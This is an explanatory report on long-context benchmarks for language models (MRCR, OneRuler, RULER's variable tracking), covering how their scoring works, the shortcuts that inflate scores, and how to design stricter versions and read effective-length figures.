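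The conversation is synthetic. In each turn, a user asks for a short piece of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks, and an assistant supplies it. In the public version, two, four or eight of these requests are identical, but each receives a different reply. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of those replies, such as the third poem about tapirs.

The rest of the conversation acts as distractors. OpenAI explains that a model can confuse the right text with a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. The model also has to count the tapir poems, since they all match the description equally well and differ only in their order. OpenAI notes that one read through the conversation is in principle enough to solve the task. Mai and Attia classify the task as retrieval, whereas *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) lists a later version, MRCR-V2, among tests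 of long-context reasoning.

The final instruction includes a string of random characters that the model must put before its answer. In one of Mai and Attia's examples, the model must write "dejbsyVpvK", then the sixth riddle about cars, and nothing else. If the string is missing, the reply scores zero, even if the model reproduces the riddle perfectly.

If the string is present, a program compares the reply with the correct text using SequenceMatcher, from Python's standard library. SequenceMatcher finds matching stretches of characters and calculates 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. An exact copy scores 1. If the correct text is 400 characters long and the model reproduces it perfectly but adds a 100-character introduction, the score is 2 × 400 / (400 + 500), or about 0.89.

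The average of these ratios is hard to interpret. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model copied the right text half the time and failed otherwise, or that most of its replies were half right. The average also depends on the number of identical requests. A model that finds every tapir poem but picks one at random will choose correctly half the time with two requests, a quarter of the time with four, and an eighth with eight.

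Testers should therefore report results separately for each number of requests, along with the shares of near-exact copies and of replies without the required string. They can also compare each failed reply with the other texts of the same kind in the conversation. If the model was supposed to return the sixth riddle and its reply closely matches the fourth, that suggests a counting error, while a reply that matches none of them suggests a different problem.

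Mai and Attia ran 100 examples per model, each no longer than 128,000 words (they split the text at spaces, so the true token counts were probably higher). Writer's Palmyra X5 had the best average, 0.256, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214. They remark that the task is computationally simple, so these scores left a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-4.1's performance remained strong up to a million tokens. The two reports are hard to reconcile from the published figures because Mai and Attia give only one average per model, which doesn't separate easier examples from harder ones.

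Scores labelled "MRCR" may also come from different tests. When Mai and Attia compared developers' earlier results, they found that Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version that outside researchers couldn't obtain. The Gemini Team says it targeted MRCR-V2 while improving its newer models. That is a reasonable use of a difficult test, but it makes Google's score weaker evidence of how those models would do on other long-context tasks.

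### When the needle may be missing

In the tests above, the answer is always in the text, and the wording of the question usually implies this. A user searching real documents often does not know whether the answer is there. Kim and colleagues built this uncertainty into OneRuler, their version of RULER. The question asks which special magic numbers the text associates with a given word, and adds: "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'."

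OneRuler uses this wording in all five of its retrieval tasks. The answer is present in four of them. In the fifth, a new task called None-NIAH, the text contains four needles, but none has the key in the question, so the correct answer is "none". The researchers tested six main models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting.

Kim and colleagues found that even on the single-needle task, models made many more errors when the prompt said the needle might be missing, particularly on long inputs. A large share of the errors were false reports that the needle was absent, and o3-mini was especially prone to them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili later saw the same pattern in GPT-5 mini when they allowed it to say that the answer was not in the text.

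A developer who leaves out this option will tend to report higher scores, because the model has no chance to make this kind of mistake. A test with only unanswerable questions would have the opposite problem, because a model that always replied "none" would score 100%. A tester needs both kinds of question, ideally with the same wording, and should report how often the model misses a needle that is present and how often it invents an answer when there isn't one.

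Kim and colleagues also found large differences in accuracy between languages. They hired native speakers or recruited volunteers to translate the instructions from English into 25 other languages, and used a different book as the filler in each. They ran 50 examples per task and language at each of four lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At the two longest lengths, Polish had the highest average accuracy on the retrieval tasks, at 88%. English came sixth, at 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom, at 62.1%.

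The gap between Polish and English is small, and some of it may come from differences between the books, since each language had only one. Chinese trails by much more. The researchers were unsure why, given that Chinese has a lot of training text and Qwen, one of the model families they tested, was trained with a particular emphasis on it. It is also hard to explain why o3-mini scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English at 128,000 tokens.

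Accuracy was lower in languages with little online text, especially on longer inputs. The gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest widened from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little text in the smaller languages when they train models to handle long inputs. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on long documents in Swahili or Tamil.

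The study's main results hold the number of tokens constant, but one Tamil document took 42,124 tokens with Gemini's tokenizer and 103,990 with Qwen's. Qwen therefore received less than half as much Tamil text as Gemini at the same token count. When the researchers repeated the comparison with identical texts, their conclusions about models and languages changed little.

They also left out refusals and replies in which a reasoning model ran out of tokens before answering. A user would experience both as failures, so a model that often did either would work less well in practice than its published accuracy suggests. When the instructions and the text were in different languages, changing the language of the instructions could shift accuracy by up to 20%.

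## Building a variable-tracking test

In RULER's multi-needle tasks, a model can find the planted facts separately and in any order. Hsieh and colleagues added variable tracking to RULER to test more than retrieval. It links the facts so that each one identifies the next. In its standard form, however, a model can get full marks without following any of the links, so a tester has to change several settings before a score is evidence that the model traced them.

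### The task

A variable is a name that stands for a value, as in algebra or computer code. To build the test, a program gives a number to one variable, adds statements that set each new variable equal to the one before, and scatters them all through the filler. The question at the end gives the number and asks for every variable that has it. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate the task with two such series:

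| X series | Y series |
|---|---|
| X1 = 12345 | Y1 = 54321 |
| X2 = X1 | Y2 = Y1 |
| X3 = X2 | Y3 = Y2 |

If the question is about 12345, the correct answer is X1, X2 and X3. Only one statement contains that number, and it assigns it to X1. The model must then find the statement with X1 on the right of the equals sign, which gives X2, and the statement with X2 on the right, which gives X3. No statement has X3 on the right, so the search ends there. The Y variables are distractors because they lead back to a different number.

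A chain is a series of assignments leading back to one value, and a hop is one assignment from variable to variable. The example has two chains of two hops each. "X1 = 12345" assigns a number, so it is not a hop. A chain of *h* hops therefore has *h* + 1 variables, and *c* chains add *c*(*h* + 1) statements to the filler. Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, also count the assignment of the number as a hop, so their "2-hop" task has one hop by RULER's definition.

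The names in the example reveal which chain each variable belongs to, so a real test needs unrelated names. One published set of prompts in RULER's format, *RULER Datasets Falcon-H1-3B-Base*, has lines such as "VAR TZM = 64886", "VAR SLJ = VAR TZM" and "VAR FLE = VAR SLJ", with the "grass is green" sentences from the passkey test in between. RULER's prompt opens with a solved example and an instruction to memorize and track the chains. The opening words of the answer follow the question and include the number of variables the model should return.

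Hsieh and colleagues designed the task as a minimal version of coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. For example, a reader of a news story may have to recognize that "Maria Lopez", "the new mayor" and "she" are the same person. In the test, the variables correspond to the expressions and the number to the person. The test leaves out most of what makes this hard in real text, because it states each link with an equals sign, while a reader of a news story has to infer the links from meaning. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check whether the task predicts performance on real documents, because they lacked realistic long-context tasks that were easy to score.

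### How a transformer can follow a chain

A transformer runs all the lookups in one layer at the same time, so a lookup that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. Suppose a model must give the value of X5, at the end of a four-hop chain, without writing anything first. Once it has found the statement "X5 = X4", it could follow the chain back one statement per layer, through X4, X3 and X2 to X1, whose statement gives the number. That would take four layers, and a 32-hop chain would take 32.

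A model can resolve the chain faster by tracing back from every statement in parallel. In the first round, X5's statement picks up X4's link to X3, so it now points two statements back. In the second, it uses X3's statement, which by then points to X1, and in the third it gets the number from X1. The distance covered doubles each round, so a chain of *h* hops needs log₂(*h* + 1) rounds, rounded up, which is three rounds for four hops and six for 32.

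The order of the statements matters because in most language models a token can draw only on earlier ones. If "X3 = X2" comes before "X2 = X1", the model can't work out X3's value at that point and must do so later, for example when it reaches the question. Shuffling the statements within a chain therefore probably makes the test harder, and a tester should report whether they are in order.

The calculation shows what a model's design allows. To see what models learn, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained two older transformers, BERT and ALBERT, on chains of 12 variables such as "a = +1; b = −a; e = +b", with the statements in random order. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT repeats the same layer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to predict every variable's value. In ALBERT, the number of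 steps resolved rose roughly linearly with the number of layers, as it would if the model took one step at a time. The relationship was less linear in BERT.

ALBERT also generalized better to longer chains. When the researchers gave the correct values for only the first six variables during training, ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth. BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh and failed beyond it. BERT generalized to longer chains when it had been pretrained on ordinary text or trained on chains of varied length, so its failure came partly from its training.

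The models that failed on longer chains had learned a shortcut that let them jump to the end of a chain and work from both ends. This is possible because the last variable is +1 if the chain has an even number of minus signs and −1 if it has an odd number, whatever the order of the steps. On chains of the length they had trained on, these models got the right answers without following each link.

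*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) used a task closer to RULER's. A transformer learned to return a variable's numerical value in short programs, where the value was up to four assignments away and other chains acted as distractors. Early in training the model gave random numbers. It then adopted a rule of thumb that favoured variables assigned early in the program, and only later learned to follow the chain. The researchers altered the network's internal states and found that it used the residual stream (the running record that each layer adds to at every token) as a memory, with particular attention heads moving information between positions.

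The middle stage matters for test design because a model that merely tends to pick early assignments will score above chance if the requested chain usually starts first. The program should therefore pick the requested chain at random. Both studies trained small models on the task itself, so their findings may not describe what a general-purpose model does with a chain in a long prompt.

### What changes when the model writes out its steps

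When a model writes "X1 = 12345, so X2 = 12345", it adds an intermediate result to its own input. It can then use all its layers again for the next hop, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* studied multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones) and found that written intermediate results work much like variables in a program, though models can also take unintended shortcuts through them.

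In *CoT-ICL Lab*, Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi trained transformers of up to 700 million parameters on synthetic tasks. They found that written steps made accuracy rise faster at every model size, and that model depth was crucial to making use of those steps.

Errors also accumulate across hops. If each hop independently succeeds 99% of the time, a model completes four hops 96% of the time and 32 hops 72% of the time. A tester should therefore report whether the model could reason before answering and, if so, how many tokens it could use.

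RULER's answer format gives some of the same help even without a reasoning stage. The answer is a list of the names in the chain, so a model that has written X1 can use it to look for X2, then use X2 to look for X3. To test whether a model can follow the chain before it writes anything, a tester can ask for the last variable's value and accept only a number. Roberts and colleagues' threads work this way. If the text contains four chains, a model that picks one of the four numbers at random will be right 25% of the time.

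### Why the standard setting does not require tracing

In the standard version, Hsieh and colleagues plant one chain with four hops, so the correct answer has five names. They chose settings at which most models did well on 4,000 tokens, to leave room for scores to fall on longer inputs. The opening of the answer includes the words "5 variables are assigned the value". In *RULER Datasets Falcon-H1-3B-Base*, all 500 examples have five expected names.

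With one chain, every variable assigned in the filler is part of the answer. The only other chain in the prompt is in the solved example at the start. The assignments look nothing like the filler's sentences about grass and sky, so a model can get full marks by listing the five names to the left of the equals signs, without using the number or following any link. The test then amounts to finding five needles in repeated filler.

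Recall-based scoring gives credit for each expected name in the reply and doesn't penalize extra ones. A model can therefore score 100% by listing every name, no matter how many chains the test has. With four chains of five names, for example, it can list all 20.

The length limit on replies may accidentally block the shortcut of listing every name. Hsieh and colleagues' code sets a limit for each task. If the limit leaves room for only 10 of the 20 names, a model that lists names in order of appearance will include about half of the right ones on average. But NVIDIA's evaluation package lets testers change the limit, and raising the limit so that a model can reason before answering also leaves room for the full list.

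There seems to be no published measurement of how often models list every name. Hsieh and colleagues do not report it, and replies to the standard version couldn't reveal it, because there the full list is the right answer. Their scores do offer some indirect evidence. The table compares variable tracking with the average of RULER's eight retrieval tasks:

| Model | Variable tracking, 4,000 tokens | Variable tracking, 128,000 tokens | Retrieval average, 128,000 tokens |
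|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 84.8 |
| Command R+ | 100.0 | 97.2 | 65.7 |
| Yi-34B | 99.8 | 76.8 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

GPT-4 and Command R+ did much better on variable tracking than on retrieval, although variable tracking should be harder if it requires retrieval and a further step. The comparison is rough because the retrieval average includes some difficult tasks, such as finding one 32-digit identifier among thousands. Still, for these two models the standard variable-tracking task was probably little more than a search for five conspicuous lines. Yi and Llama did worse on variable tracking than on retrieval, so for some models it was hard in a way that the retrieval tasks were not.

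Hsieh and colleagues also found that variable tracking formed a separate cluster from retrieval in the comparison they used to select RULER's tasks, which suggests that the task measures something different. But the difference may not come from tracing variables, because variable tracking is one of only two RULER tasks with a solved example in the prompt, and some models tended to copy the example instead of answering.

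A more recent result also suggests that the task can be easy. In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to work with a limited cache, which stores the information that attention uses from earlier tokens. The cache had room for 32,768 tokens, about an eighth of a 256,000-token input, and a rule determined what to discard. The model scored 99.4% on RULER's variable tracking under the best of three rules, and 79.6% and 33.2% under the other two.

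Under all three rules, scores were higher on variable tracking than on a single-needle task from RULER. The gap was widest under the middle rule, at 79.6% against 43.0%. A model that misses a single needle more than half the time should struggle even more to assemble a five-part chain. The comparison is not clean, because the researchers fine-tuned for each task and the two tasks may use different filler. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that variable tracking requires a lot of tracing.

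### A stricter version

The simplest fix is to include several chains and count a reply as correct only if it contains exactly the right names, so a model that lists every name scores zero. Testers who prefer partial credit can use the F1 score, which combines the share of expected names the model found with the share of its listed names that are correct. A reply that lists every name from *c* chains of equal length gets an F1 score of 2/(1 + *c*). That is 67% with two chains and 40% with four, so two chains are too few to clearly penalize the shortcut.

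Seeger and colleagues found that lenient scoring can hide excess output. When they trained the model without the cache limit and then ran it with the limit, its replies became far too long and mostly nonsense. Yet on four question-answering datasets, there was no significant difference between this model and the one trained with the limit when any reply containing the right answer counted as correct. Under a stricter rule, the difference was large on most of the datasets.

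RULER's code lets the tester set the number of chains and hops, but the other changes take some programming:

- Mix the statements from different chains together. If each chain has its own stretch of text, a model can find the number and return the names nearby.
- Leave out the number of expected names, or give the chains different lengths so that the count carries less information. The question should still ask for *all* the variables.
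- Use each name only once, and avoid names that are English words or parts of other names, since a scorer that looks for the name anywhere in the reply could find it by accident.

Adding hops lengthens the chain, but it also increases the number of names to return and brings the statements closer together. In a 128,000-token haystack, five statements at random positions are about 21,000 tokens apart on average, and 33 are about 3,800 apart. The tester therefore needs a control to tell which of these differences caused a change in the score.

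A suitable control has the same number of statements but no hops. Each variable gets its number directly, as in "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = 12345". The model still has to find the same number of scattered lines and separate them from distractors, so any further loss on the linked version is the cost of following links. Four versions, run at the same lengths, would separate the main skills:

| Version | Statements in the filler | Correct reply | What it adds |
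|---|---|---|---|
| RULER's standard | One chain of five variables | Five names | Finding several scattered lines |
| No hops | Four numbers, each given directly to five variables | Five names | Sorting the lines by number |
| Four chains | Four chains of five variables | Five names | Following links, with each name written out |
| Last value | Four chains of five variables | One number | Following links before writing anything |

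The last version works as intended only if the model cannot write out its reasoning before answering. If it can, this version mostly duplicates the test above.

### Errors as chains and hops increase

Hsieh and colleagues also ran harder variable-tracking tests on Yi-34B, again including inputs longer than its advertised context window. Adding hops or chains lowered its score a lot. With more hops, the score fell steadily as the input grew. With more chains, the largest losses came beyond 128,000 tokens, so the window limit may partly explain them.

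Yi sometimes gave an empty reply or named variables from other chains. Models that did not copy the solved example often made the same mistakes. Recall-based scoring penalizes a model for leaving out correct variables but not for adding ones from other chains. Yi's scores with several chains may therefore understate how often it mixed up the chains.

On long inputs, Yi also often copied text from the solved example at the start of the prompt. This was clearest in another RULER task, in which the model lists the most common words. Over 80% of Yi's output at 128,000 tokens was a string from the example, although it never did this on short inputs. When the researchers removed the example, Yi copied the beginning of the input instead.

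A tester can check whether a model copies from the example by using names there that never appear in the test and counting how many replies contain them. Copying is a different problem from failing to follow a chain of variable assignments, but recall-based scoring gives both a zero if the reply contains none of the right names.

### Models trained on the task

Developers of new architectures often train a small model on variable tracking and then lengthen the input. Scores from such models need more careful interpretation, because the model may have learned features of the training examples. Das and colleagues tested for this with their own model, MemReasoner, which stores an encoding of each line in a separate memory. It searches the memory repeatedly, using each result to adjust the next search. They compared it with RMT, a transformer that passes a small set of memory tokens between segments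 of text, and Mamba, which compresses the text into a state of fixed size.

The models trained on inputs of at most 14 lines with no filler. The test inputs were then lengthened to as much as 16,000 tokens with the "grass is green" sentences. In the easier task, each number was assigned directly to one variable. RMT scored 100% without filler and 5.7% at 1,000 tokens. Mamba did better than RMT at 1,000 tokens but dropped sharply at 4,000, while MemReasoner scored 100% at every length.

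With one link to follow ("2-hop" in the paper), RMT scored only 74.6% even without filler, and 3% on the inputs with the most assignments, although its training had included inputs of that size. The researchers say RMT had learned a shortcut that worked on the training examples but not on new ones. MemReasoner scored 28.1% when it learned from final answers alone, and above 90% at every length when the researchers also marked the relevant lines in 1% of the training examples.

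They also trained models on the linked task and tested them on the easier one. Without marked lines, RMT scored 0.8% and Mamba 1.2%, even with no filler, while MemReasoner scored 100% at lengths up to 4,000 tokens. A fine-tuned model that scores well at one setting may therefore do poorly at another, even a simpler one.

The study's test of unseen answers used a different task. In its variable-tracking data, every name was one letter repeated five times, such as "AAAAA", so only 26 names were possible and the test could hardly contain new ones. To test new answers, Das and colleagues turned to bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories in which characters move between six places, and replaced the places with others (the office became a library, for example). Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

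| Model | One relevant fact: original places | One relevant fact: new places | Two relevant facts: original places | Two relevant facts: new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT | 97.7 | 44.7 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| Mamba | 100 | 74.4 | 95 | 34.5 |
| MemReasoner | 100 | 98.6 | 39.5 | 20.7 |

RMT and Mamba had evidently learned the six possible answers to some extent, as well as how to find them. MemReasoner held up with new places when a question required one fact. When it required two, accuracy was 99.6% with the original places but 63.9% with new ones, even after the researchers marked the relevant lines in all its training examples. A variable-tracking test of a fine-tuned model should therefore use names in a form that its training data did not contain.

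MemReasoner's good results also depended on choices that suit the test. The researchers fixed the number of searches in advance to match the number of links. Before its final search, the model discarded the lines least relevant to the question, which is easy when the filler repeats the same few sentences. The models in the main experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the results do not show how a large general-purpose model would handle the same prompts.

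### Variables that never change

RULER's variable-tracking task gives each variable one value and never changes it, so the order of the statements doesn't affect the right answer. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model can track a value that changes. In code and stories, order can matter. If a story places John in the bathroom and later has him go to the garden, the answer to "Where is John?" depends on which sentence came last. Das and colleagues had to add a component to MemReasoner to record order, because the system they built on stored facts without their order.

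A tester can reassign variables partway through the text, but the rules have to be clear. Suppose the text contains "X1 = 12345", then "X2 = X1", then "X1 = 54321". In most programming languages, X2 keeps the number it received, so X2 ends as 12345 and X1 as 54321. A reader who took "X2 = X1" as a lasting equation would give both variables the new number. The prompt should therefore state that each assignment copies the value at that moment.

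RULER's question also needs rewording. It asks for variables that "are assigned the value" 12345, which is true of X1 at one point in the text. The question should instead ask which variables have that value at the end. The correct answer is then X2 alone, and a model that ignores order and returns every name linked to 12345 will include X1.

Filler must not accidentally change the answer. When Das and colleagues padded bAbI stories with extra movements, they added no later movements for the character in the deciding sentence. Likewise, later statements in a variable-tracking test may reassign any variable except the ones in the answer, unless the program that builds the test recalculates the answer after each change.

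## Computing a score and reading it

Developers rarely report variable-tracking scores separately. They usually give one RULER score for each input length, which averages variable tracking with 12 other tasks, or an "effective length" calculated from those averages. Both figures depend on choices that a reader can't see from the number alone.

### From replies to one number

Hsieh and colleagues score each reply by recall, the fraction of the expected strings that the reply contains. Seeger and colleagues, who reused the rule, explain that the program ignores capitalization and leading and trailing spaces. If the task asks for ten words and the reply contains seven of them, it scores 0.7, whatever else it contains.

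The comparison is literal, so it can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the expected number is 4821730 and the model writes "4,821,730", it scores zero. If the expected answer were "no", the reply "I do not know" would score full marks, because "not" and "know" both contain "no".

Seeger and colleagues also point out that nobody could apply this rule when using a model, because picking the right answer out of the reply requires already knowing it. They consider this acceptable for RULER, whose prompts tightly specify the form of the answer. Their own limits on reply length, 30 tokens for variable tracking and 120 for a list of ten words, also leave little room for extra text.

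The rest is averaging. The 500 replies to a task at one length give a task score, and the 13 task scores give the score for that length, which therefore rests on 6,500 replies. Each task counts equally, so the kinds of task do not:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 61.5% |
| Variable tracking | 1 | 7.7% |
| Word counting | 2 | 15.4% |
| Question answering | 2 | 15.4% |

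A model that scored zero on variable tracking and 100% on everything else would average 12/13, or 92.3%. A reader who saw only that figure would probably conclude that the model handled long inputs well.

Real averages hide weaknesses in the same way. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 87.4%, which Hsieh and colleagues counted as satisfactory, but it scored only 54.1% on word counting. It scored 99.6% on retrieval and 98.8% on variable tracking, and the average implies about 66% on question answering.

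### Word counting and question answering

Hsieh and colleagues added the two word-counting tasks as a stand-in for summarization, where the relevant information makes up much of the text instead of one sentence. In common words extraction, the model reads a numbered list of English words and must name the ten most common. Each of these appears 30 times, and every other word appears three times. Longer inputs contain more uncommon words, but the ten common words still take up 300 entries.

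In frequent words extraction, the text consists of made-up words, and the model must name the three most frequent. The program draws the words from a Zeta distribution, in which the word of rank *k* makes up *k*^(−α)/ζ(α) of the text. RULER sets α to 2, so the top five words make up about 61%, 15%, 6.8%, 3.8% and 2.4%. The program replaces the top-ranked word with dots, which the prompt tells the model to ignore, so the right answers are the words ranked second to fourth. The hardest part is telling the fourth from the fifth, which is about two-thirds as common. Lowering α narrows that gap and makes the task harder.

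A model may not need to use the whole text for either task. In frequent words extraction, the proportions are the same at every length, so a large enough sample of the text gives the right answer. In common words extraction, the last eighth of the list would contain each common word about four times and would leave out most of the uncommon words.

An experiment by Seeger and colleagues fits this reasoning. One of their three rules for the limited cache keeps mostly the last eighth of the input. Under that rule, their fine-tuned model found a single needle 13% of the time, but scored 94.1% on the common-words task and 100% on the frequent-words task. The model processed the earlier text before discarding it, so it may have carried some information forward. Even so, a high counting score is weak evidence that a model can combine information from every part of a document.

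A model can also answer without counting. Hsieh and colleagues found that on long inputs, Mistral 7B sometimes gave "the", "an" and "a" as the most common words, which are common in English but had nothing to do with the list.

The question-answering tasks use questions from two existing datasets with short texts. Answering a SQuAD question takes one paragraph, while a HotpotQA question takes facts from more than one. The program hides the paragraphs that contain the answer among others from the same dataset, adding more to reach the required length. The question is related in meaning to the right paragraph but contains no key that the model can match exactly, and the researchers found these tasks harder for models than the needle tasks.

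With more paragraphs in the input, Yi-34B's score fell towards its score with no documents. Some of its answers on long inputs were the same as those it gave without documents. So part of a question-answering score comes from knowledge stored in the model's weights. Both datasets are public, so models may have seen the questions in training.

The two question-answering tasks also lower the highest average that a model is likely to reach. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.9% on them even at 4,000 tokens. A model that scored 80% on them and 100% on the other 11 tasks would average 96.9%, so a model that averages 96% or 97% may be close to perfect on everything else.

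### Effective length

Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest input on which it reaches a pass mark of 85.6%. This is the score of Llama2-7B, a small chat model with a 4,000-token window, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. They tested six lengths, each double the one before, so an effective length of 64,000 means that the model passed at 64,000 and failed at 128,000. A value of ">128,000" means that it passed at the longest length they tried.

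The table gives 2024 results for some of the 17 models tested. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the table is still useful for testing the measure. The last two columns are weighted averages over all six lengths.

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Average favouring long inputs | Average favouring short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
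| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | >128,000 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 89.0 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 85.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 79.6 | 92.3 |
| GLM4 9B | 1 million | 64,000 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
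| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 85.4 | 91.3 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 90.3 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | <4,000 | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 69.9 | 75.7 |

Effective length doesn't measure how far a model's score falls beyond that length, so a model with a longer effective length can do worse on very long documents. Llama 3.1 70B has twice the effective length of Llama 3.1 8B, but at 128,000 tokens it scored 66.6% and the 8B model scored 77.0%. The 8B model was ahead on retrieval (92.6% against 78.9%), variable tracking and question answering, and slightly behind on word counting. Its effective length is shorter because it missed the pass mark at 64,000 tokens by 0.9 points.

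At 32,000 tokens, Gradient's version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.2 points below the threshold, which halved its effective length to 16,000. That gap is smaller than the sampling error. For a task with a true score of *p* and 500 examples, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500). Combining the 13 tasks, using this model's published scores for each kind, gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for the average. The threshold is Llama2-7B's score, which also comes from a sample, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.5. With a new set of examples, the model could easily have met the threshold.

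Other results are equally close. In the longer table in Hsieh and colleagues' code repository, InternLM2.5 7B failed at 8,000 tokens by 0.1 points, and Gradient's Llama 3 8B passed at 16,000 by the same margin. Some labels in that table don't follow the rule. Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M are both listed with an effective length of more than 128,000 tokens, although they scored 85.1% and 84.4% at 128,000, so it's worth checking the scores as well as the labels.

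The pass mark of 85.6% also doesn't match the Llama2-7B scores it is based on. The model's published scores at 4,000 tokens are 96.9% for retrieval, 89.7% for variable tracking, 84.8% for word counting and 49.7% for question answering. Weighted by the number of tasks, they average 87.2%. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so one of Llama2-7B's figures is probably wrong. If the correct mark is 87.2%, GPT-4's effective length drops from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens, because it scored 87.0% at 64,000.

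The researchers use different marks in other cases, such as 79.4% for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. LongLoRA, a base model, has an effective length of 8,000 by that mark and would have less than 4,000 by the mark for chat models.

Each kind of task also has its own threshold, again taken from Llama2-7B. GPT-4 therefore has an effective length of 128,000 tokens for question answering, where it scored 59.0% at that length, but only 32,000 for retrieval, even though it scored 90.9% at 64,000. Effective length shows how long the input can get before a model falls below the Llama2-7B threshold, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's answers are good enough to use.

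Effective length also mixes general ability with the effect of input length. LWM 7B has an effective length below 4,000 tokens because it failed at the shortest input, yet its score fell only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell 30. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this tension between a model's score on short inputs and its decline on longer ones. Reporting the 4,000-token score next to the others shows both.

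### The two weighted averages

A pass mark separates models only crudely, so Hsieh and colleagues rank them by two weighted averages of their scores at the six lengths. The first gives more weight to long inputs and the second to short ones. The published figures match weights of 1 to 6, each divided by their sum, 21. In the first average, the 128,000-token score counts for 29% and the 4,000-token score for 5%. The second average reverses these weights.

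The choice of weights can change the ranking. Qwen2 72B ranked fourth of 17 models when short inputs counted more and ninth when long inputs counted more, while GLM4 9B moved from sixth to third. The right weights depend on how long the user's inputs will be, so neither ranking is more correct in general.

Hsieh and colleagues say the weights should ideally match how often each length occurs in real use, and a reader with the full table can calculate that average. If 90% of a user's inputs are about 8,000 tokens long and the rest about 64,000, Qwen2 averages 94.5% and GLM4 92.2%. If the inputs are split evenly between the two lengths, GLM4 averages 89.8% and Qwen2 88.0%.

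Any average over lengths also depends on how the tester treats inputs that exceed the model's window. DBRX, with a window of 32,000 tokens, scored 2.4% at 64,000 and zero at 128,000. Its plain average is 56.3% over all six lengths but 83.9% over the four that fit its window. The repository's table also lists EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, whose window is 64,000 tokens, with an average of 84.2% over only five lengths. With a zero for the missing length, as in DBRX's case, the average would be 70.2%.

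### Why two published scores may not be comparable

Sampling error is often the smaller problem. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ran RULER on 16 models at three lengths and gave standard errors. Three of those models also have scores in the repository, from Hsieh and colleagues for Llama 3.1 and from the developers for Qwen3:

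| Model | Source of score | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repository | 95.5 | 91.6 | 87.4 |
| | Sassella and colleagues | 95.0 | 93.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Repository | 96.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| | Sassella and colleagues | 94.8 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Repository | 95.1 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| | Sassella and colleagues | 92.7 | 91.0 | 89.0 |

Four of the nine pairs differ by more than a point, and the largest gap is 2.4 points, while the standard errors in the newer run are only 0.3 to 0.4. A two-point difference between scores from different laboratories is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Several details of the set-up can cause such gaps.

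An input's measured length depends on the tokenizer. Under the repository's instructions, testers set the tokenizer for each model, using GPT-4's for OpenAI models and Gemini's own for Gemini. Seeger and colleagues tested a Qwen model on inputs measured with GPT-4's tokenizer. They also counted the space reserved for the reply as part of the length, while other testers may add it on top.

Chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, also differ. For most of the open-weight chat models, Hsieh and colleagues put the opening words of the answer at the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the sentence. For GPT-4, they put those words at the end of the user's message and added an instruction to answer directly without explanation. GPT-4 was therefore freer in how it answered. Seeger and colleagues used no chat template. Hsieh and colleagues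 did only preliminary tests of prompt wording, so how much these differences affect RULER scores is largely unknown.

Testers sometimes change the tasks. FILM-7B's developers removed the solved example from the common words extraction task. Some models copy from that example on long inputs, so removing it could raise or lower a score.

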